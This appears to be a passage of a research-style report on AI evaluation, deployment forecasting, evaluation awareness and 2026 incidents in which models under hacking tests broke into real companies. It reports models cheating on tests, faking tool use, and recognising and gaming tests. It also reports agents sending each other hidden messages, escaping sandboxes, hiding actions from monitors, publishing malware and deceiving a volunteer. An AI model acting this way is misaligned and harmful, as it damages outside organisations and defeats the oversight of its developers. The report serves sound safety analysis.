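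Grading can distort a result even more. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports how the model's 50 per cent time horizon depended on the scoring rule:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
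| Left out | 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also be able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success clearly overstates it. The choice of rule could therefore determine whether a model counts as having crossed a capability threshold.

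Automated graders also make errors. FAR.AI's grader missed nearly a quarter of real jailbreaks. Anthropic warns that AI graders may miss harmful information, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. In separate guidance on tests of users' wellbeing, Anthropic recommends checking graders against human experts, reporting how often they agree, and considering a different model for scoring.

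Testers can also measure the wrong model without realising it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 refused some testers' prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, this happened 100 per cent of the time. The scores therefore describe the product rather than Fable 5 itself.

### Forecasting new models from old conversations

OpenAI tried to avoid artificial prompts altogether. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how its researchers forecast a new model's behaviour from conversations with an older one:

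1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removed information that could identify users.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model wrote the next reply.
4. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. Software also searched for new kinds.
5. After the new model's release, the same graders scored its real conversations, so the researchers could compare the forecast with the outcome.

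The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers used conversations with GPT-5 to forecast GPT-5.1, those with GPT-5.1 to forecast GPT-5.2, and those with GPT-5.2 to forecast GPT-5.4. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect, but fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results.

Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were very accurate. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

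| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. With that warning, a developer could have retrained the model before release.

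The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had carried out a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate. They acknowledge that errors this large limit how much people can rely on the method in its current form.

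To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations that people had already had with it. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come mainly from the replay. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the replay differed because it ran the model through different software from the live product, and they have since corrected this. Only forecasts for later models can show whether the correction works.

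### Was the simulation better than simpler forecasts?

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, which reuses real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with the simulation on forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

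When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, help with violent wrongdoing became less common in real use. The simulation predicted this decrease, but failures on Challenging Prompts more than doubled. Extremist content later became over five times as common with GPT-5.4, although there were no failures on Challenging Prompts before or after the change. Hard prompts can expose a serious weakness, but a model's failure rate on them may poorly predict how often ordinary users will encounter it.

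The evidence that the simulation gives better rates is weaker. The simulation came closer than Challenging Prompts for six of nine kinds of forbidden content (*p* = 0.047). The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and those did not clearly beat Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.13). They improved the replay after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the results. They later corrected an error that had made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. Because they made the correction after seeing the results, they do not treat the final comparison as confirmation.

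The simulation was also compared with an even simpler method, which assumes that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). GPT-5.4 was similar to GPT-5.2 in many ways, which helped the simpler method.

The simulation was more accurate than the simple guess in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about these cases, but the comparison favours the simulation because the simple guess is wrong by at least that factor in all of them. Developers also don't know in advance which behaviours will change. If the simulation predicts a large increase, they have to decide whether to believe it, and the failure on calculator hacking shows that the opposite forecast can be badly wrong too.

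Across the three releases, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast that copied the old rates would probably also correlate strongly, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. The median error in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is easier to interpret. It was 1.5 times, which means that a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might get a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

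The method can also find faults that nobody thought to test for. Its automated search would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, according to a retrospective check. For GPT-5.4, the search found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues assume that the search catches anything that appears at least ten times. On that assumption, it should catch a fault with a true rate of 0.003 per cent, which would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of this size. A large sample does not help, however, if the search overlooks subtle faults.

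OpenAI says that simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handled a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit would still occur nearly 5,000 times a day. A catastrophic failure that happened once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore treats simulation as an addition to red teaming and other targeted tests, in which testers deliberately look for rare failures.

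### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, became widely known in 2025. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it thought they were testing it. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will treat real users.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed separate copies of the model complete records of conversations and tasks, and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how people will grade or supervise it.

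| Sign of awareness | Ordinary tests | Simulation | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model labels the record a test | 99.7% on average | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.8% to 76% | 0.08% | 0.12% |

The ordinary tests covered six groups, including mathematics questions, coding tasks and tests for deceptive behaviour. The model recognised nearly all of them as tests, often from obvious clues such as an exam-question format or a request for a file named as a solution. When it mistook real use for a test, the person was usually trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

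To see how this could affect a result, suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the conversations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. It would take only about 28 of 10,000 ordinary test prompts to be real, so testers would expect about 0.3 failures. It would take about 9,490 of 10,000 simulated conversations to be real, so they would expect about 95.

Asking a copy of the model to spot tests gives a worst-case estimate of the model's awareness, which may be too high because the copy may notice clues that the model ignores while it works. The two searches of the model's reasoning come closer to what it considered at the time, but they may underestimate its awareness because they find only what it writes down.

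OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi quotes it, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make its alignment scores weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. GPT-6 Astra's system card had already cautioned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

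Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. This figure isn't comparable with those for GPT-5.2 because the tests were different. thezvi expects future Astra models to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. Developers would be wise to plan for that, although more signs of awareness in one model do not prove that it will happen.

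Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common in Anthropic's own models than the company believes. A model might also deliberately underperform in a test of its dangerous abilities to seem safer than it is.

A model that knows it is being tested doesn't always behave better, and may break rules to pass. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident became focused on solving a hacking evaluation and tried to get information about it.

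### Can better testing solve the problem?

Developers have begun to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against evaluation awareness to an automated tool that tests models in varied conversations. Anthropic also bases some test scenarios on records of real work inside the company. These methods remove obvious clues that a model is being tested, but a more capable model may notice subtler ones.

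Realistic tests are especially hard to build for agents, because testers can't safely let an unreleased model change live systems. OpenAI's researchers replayed about 120,000 coding sessions from the company's own staff and had another model simulate the responses of the software tools. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra material, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

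The judge and the model that imitated the tools were both based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might detect differences that they missed. The study also does not show how people will use a new model's abilities. Old conversations contain few requests for things the old model could not do, and a user who gave up after a refusal never wrote the message that might have worked on the new model. OpenAI found no meaningful gain from simulating several replies in a row, but it was forecasting common faults. Testers who want to know what a persistent attacker can achieve still need the longer conversations that Anthropic recommends.

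Using several independent measures protects against the failure of any one test. Suppose that three tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 per cent. Now suppose that there is also a 10 per cent chance that the model recognises all three and hides the fault. The chance of missing it rises to:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.11, or 11 per cent.

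A fourth test of the same kind would barely help. The developer needs evidence that holds even if the model can detect tests, such as records of its training or analysis of its internal workings. In its risk report, Anthropic bases separate arguments on its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, alignment tests, and safeguards that should limit the harm if the other arguments fail. These arguments are only partly independent, since much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models also comes from tests and monitoring.

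Comparing forecasts with real use is the most direct check, and OpenAI's study shows that a developer can do it. But it finds faults only after users have encountered them, so it is unsuitable for harms as severe as a biological attack. It also relies on the same graders before and after release. If a grader always misses a certain kind of lie, the forecast and the rate measured in use will agree even though both are wrong.

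OpenAI's study also excluded business customers, API use, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. These exclusions protect privacy, but someone planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat or refuse permission, so the real rate of deliberate misuse could be higher than the study's figures.

Outsiders can make a rougher check using public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is too unreliable to settle a close comparison between models, but an independent tester could use it to spot a large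 discrepancy. Developers could make the check much stronger by publishing their forecasts in the system card at release and adding the actual rates a few weeks later.

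## Do these controls reduce risk, and can they add to it?

Testing has led developers to repair real flaws, make models harder to attack and hold back at least one release. No published study appears to show that testing has reduced real-world harm. Testing has also caused some harm. In 2026, models taking hacking tests broke into real companies' systems, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had such cases.

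### How strong is the evidence of benefit?

| Evidence | Example | Strength | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found and fixed | CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI blocked within a business day | Strong for the flaw itself | An attacker might never have used it |
| Gains after retraining | GPT-5.6 Sol's training on GPT-Red's attacks | Fairly strong for similar attacks | Attackers can change their methods |
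| Changed release decisions | OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Moderate | Nobody knows what the model would have done |
| Expert opinion | Surveys of AI specialists | Weak | The experts have not seen the outcomes either |

Repairs give the clearest evidence that these controls reduce risk, if testers can show that an attack worked before the repair and fails after it. Often they can show only that the attack worked. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a way for AI agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs. Even a verified repair may prevent little harm if an attacker can use several other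 methods.

A lower failure rate counts as a benefit of testing only if the testing caused it. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red meets this condition, because OpenAI used the attacks themselves in training. A larger improvement at Anthropic probably does not meet it. Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes a simulated hacking exercise based on real incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had not closely tracked the underlying fault before it analysed the incidents, and it suspects that other changes to its training explain the improvement. Comparing the newer models only with Mythos 5 also exaggerates the progress, because two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, took such actions in just 21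 and 22 per cent of runs.

Decisions to stop or go back are more convincing when the developer loses time or work as a result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two examples from the monitoring of training, which is closely related to testing. In February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, and flagged more than 10 per cent of them as faulty. Both decisions look serious, but nobody can say how much harm the discarded version would have done.

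To link testing to fewer harms, researchers would have to compare the harms caused in use by models that had more testing with those caused by similar models that had less. Such a study is difficult because the worst harms are rare, developers test all their leading models, and successful prevention leaves few harms to count. The lack of one therefore doesn't mean that testing has no effect. Because of these difficulties, researchers have mostly asked experts for their opinions.

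### Three surveys of experts

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 invited, 51 replied. The questionnaire listed 50 possible practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks). 98 per cent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that these companies should do red teaming, dangerous-capability evaluations and third-party audits. But on average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements, so the survey does little to separate the best measures from the merely sensible ones.

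In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked more directly whether a measure would effectively reduce a given risk. Of the 303 experts they approached, 76 took part. The experts rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The ranges below run from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

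| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release, including dangerous-capability evaluations | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit of a model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests for dangerous capabilities | 63–83% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

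Almost two-thirds of the experts included third-party audits in the ten measures they would combine. Bug bounties were among the 27 measures listed, but not among the eight that Uuk and colleagues singled out as priorities. Red teaming was not listed separately, although many respondents wanted audits to include it.

These percentages are shares of experts, so an audit that 80 per cent of them think would help might still prevent only a small share of the harm. Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well, and a competent regulator oversaw it. Most red teaming in the United States meets none of those conditions. Only about 12 of the 76 respondents specialised in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and only about six worked in industry, where they might have seen how testing goes wrong in practice.

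MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the newest survey, reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's. The 272 participants estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage, by 2030. They put that chance at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the risks if organisations carried on as they were, but only five stayed above 10 per cent if organisations and governments made "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts".

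The experts expected mitigation to help with many risks. But the second future includes every reasonable measure, from better security to new laws, and the study doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from testing. The five risks that stayed above 10 per cent included dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, which are the risks that frontier developers test for most.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

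Expert agreement is most informative when experts regularly learn whether their judgments were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody has seen a large set of comparable AI models released with and without red teaming, so the experts surveyed were reasoning from other industries and general principles. Their reasoning may be good, but surveying more people who reason the same way would add little evidence.

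A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Take a measure that has an even chance of being effective. An expert would endorse it 90 per cent of the time if it works and 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't, because it sounds sensible either way. One endorsement raises the chance that it works to:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53, or 53 per cent.

Fifty independent endorsements would raise it above 99 per cent, but if all fifty experts had read the same papers and been persuaded by the same argument, their endorsements might be worth little more than one. AI safety is a small field, and the surveys drew partly on people who had published in it or whom colleagues recommended. People who worry about AI risk may also have been more willing to reply. The surveys are still useful for showing that few specialists object to testing and for choosing what to study first.

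### Tests that reached real companies

The 2026 incidents came to light between July and September.

| Who ran or commissioned the test | How the models reached real systems | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of an isolated environment | Intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere, with some private data taken |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | A setup error left internet access open | Intrusions at several organisations; malicious software ran on 15 outside systems |
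| Google | A setup error left internet access open | Intrusions at three companies; Google reports no harm |
| Meta | A setup error left internet access open | Intrusion at one company |
| AISI | The institute had allowed internet access | Attempts to deceive real people; AISI has found no resulting harm |

OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another, found previously unknown flaws in the systems confining them, and went online to look for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Most of the agents didn't need to do this even to cheat, because they already had the correct answer, but they wrongly assumed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident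 and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. In early July the security team repaired the affected system after an outage and restarted the tests, because the managers in charge did not know about the messages.

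OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

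OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that turned up three incidents, and the company later found a fourth. Irregular had built the tests in all four. The instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database of live customer or business records. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
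- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library for programmers. The software stayed up for about an hour, and the model used what it collected to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped once it recognised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

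By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic paused its hacking evaluations and added a monitor that can block an action before it happens. It also gave outside testers new rules, under which they should cut off the internet by default, check before each evaluation that the connection is closed, watch the run live, and tell the model what it must not do. An instruction such as "do not use the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas falsely telling the model that there is no internet can encourage it to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate.

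An error by the same contractor, Irregular, affected both Google and Meta. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular told the developers in late July and has since fixed the known problems. Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's case became public only in September, when a newspaper reported it. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that it had no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Gemini did stop in all three cases, but only after entering the companies' systems, so the isolation had failed each time. Outsiders can't judge how risky such tests are if developers report only some of the failures.

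An outside tester can bring skills and independence that a developer lacks. But the shared error also shows that when developers rely on a few specialist firms, one firm's mistake can affect most of the industry at once.

### Did the tests cause the harm or reveal it?

AISI's case was different because the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. It wanted to see what models could do with the resources of a human attacker, and it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. AISI's *Incident Report* finds that agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour, but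 they had no live monitoring designed for the test. AISI now requires a reason for each grant of internet access and is building monitors that can intervene during a run.

In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that made 100,000 runs should expect about four intrusions. AISI's rate was 8 per cent. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since most of Anthropic's runs probably stayed offline, but they suggest that isolation prevents most intrusions.

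Much of the danger came from the test conditions. The testers had removed safeguards, told capable models to hack something, and let them keep trying for hours. OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software around the ordinary ChatGPT product can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The filters Anthropic uses on its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. A customer using the same models would therefore have been much less likely to accidentally cause an attack.

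The tests did not create the underlying behaviour, though. OpenAI's agents had begun to leave messages and reach the internet during training, weeks before the evaluation that led them to Hugging Face. Without its hacking tests, OpenAI would still have had a model with the same tendencies, but would have known less about them.

Tasks that were impossible or seemed so made matters worse in all three detailed accounts. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some of Anthropic's models could not reach their intended targets, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. Testers can reduce this risk by checking that every task is solvable, but that would rule out problems with no known solution, which evaluators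 use to measure the best models.

In August, after Meta's disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter to the company calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Containment rules would have addressed the common cause of the incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta, but they might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which broke through a barrier the company had already tested.

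### Dangerous findings and the people who handle them

A successful test produces something an attacker would want: a working jailbreak, a list of a model's hacking skills, or a version of the model without its safeguards. Attackers may look for these at testing organisations too. METR (2026) calls the two attacks on its systems this year near-misses. In the second, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake.

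Researchers sometimes create a dangerous model in order to study it. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks it knew the model could cheat on. In simulations, the model then attacked outside companies, interfered with its own rewards and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, it carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of Anthropic's ordinary models did. The experiment is useful evidence that rewarding cheating in training can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere, but it also left Anthropic with a model that would be dangerous outside a simulation.

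Secrecy limits these dangers but makes the findings less useful. Anthropic published the record of what Mythos 5 did so that other researchers could check its analysis, and held back the records of other incidents to protect the victims. That seems a fair compromise for an attack that has already happened, but it works less well for biology, where the record might contain the dangerous instructions.

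There seem to be no good figures on how many testers suffer lasting harm from the disturbing material they read. The effects of overload are easier to see. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, which let those tasks stay in use longer. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who expects METR's six-person team at Anthropic to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with the documents.

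### False reassurance

Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests of Claude Mythos 5 gave no warning of behaviour this severe. Anthropic had seen milder forms of it, but had never given a model a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added such an exercise, and expects that its tests still have other gaps.

A monitor can give false reassurance too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

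Developers can also draw the wrong lesson from their first findings. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and took some comfort from the research model having stopped. By September, it had concluded that its models had explained away evidence and acted recklessly. When it reran the research model from points in the incident, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction.

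False reassurance does most damage when it leads a developer to take more risk. Assume, with invented figures, that one model in five has a serious flaw, that a test catches 60 per cent of such flaws, and that the developer fixes everything the test catches. The share of models released with a flaw falls from 20 per cent to 8 per cent. But if a pass also persuades the developer to give each model to three times as many people, the expected harm changes from 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 to:

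0.08 × 3 = 0.24

In this example, expected harm rose by a fifth even though the test worked and every reported flaw was fixed. Testing reduces harm here only if the extra confidence multiplies exposure by less than 2.5. The calculation leaves out the added benefits that the wider release would bring.

### Does testing give cover to bad releases?

Some critics think testing mainly helps companies justify releases that should not happen. A system card full of test results looks responsible and can shift the debate from whether to release a model to whether the developer tested it enough. Krell fears that small audit teams produce "sampling error dressed up as assurance". Developers' rules can also allow a release despite worrying results. A Critical rating did not prevent OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra, and few companies say in advance what result would make them stop.

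The usual reply is that without testing, companies would still release their models but know less about them. Krell himself would rather have METR inside Anthropic than not. Without testing, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra, and ChatGPT Agent would have kept a serious flaw until someone else found it.

Which side is right depends on what would happen without the test. Testing is almost certainly better than ignorance if the model would be released anyway, but a weak test can do harm if it removes doubts that would otherwise have prevented the release. The reply seems stronger for most releases today, because no US law requires a model to pass a test and competition gives companies a strong reason to go ahead. The objection has more force when a company is deciding whether to widen access, or when a customer or regulator relies on the result without checking what the test covered.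 The objection also covers the developer's option not to release the model at all, which the reply omits.

Companies could weaken the objection by committing, before they run a test, to what score counts as failing. If a developer would have explained away a bad result rather than consider stopping the release, a good result is closer to publicity than to evidence.

### How to measure the net effect

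Researchers could measure part of these controls' effect on risk by randomising extra testing. Several developers would list the features they planned to launch, such as access to email or control of a web browser. All the features would get the usual tests, so nobody would have to release an untested model, and a random half would also get a month of additional red teaming. Over the next six months, independent reviewers who did not know which features were in which group would count the serious incidents in each group, including any that the testing itself had caused.

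If extra testing cut the share of features with a serious incident from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, the trial would need about 435 features in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Few developers are likely to launch 870 comparable features in a reasonable time, so developers would have to pool their results. Some repairs prompted by the extra testing would also protect features in the group without it, so the trial would understate the benefit of testing. Researchers could not measure catastrophes in a trial of this size. They would have to count near-misses and assume, without proof, that whatever reduces near-misses also reduces catastrophes.

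A second experiment could measure false reassurance. Researchers would give people who make release decisions identical files on invented models, except that half the files would include a pass on a test too weak to mean much. If the people who saw the pass approved wider access more often, the difference would show how much a pass increases exposure. Using this result and the incident counts from the first trial, researchers could roughly estimate whether testing prevents more harm than it causes. Both studies depend on developers reporting every test that goes wrong, along with the number of runs, as Anthropic and AISI did this summer.
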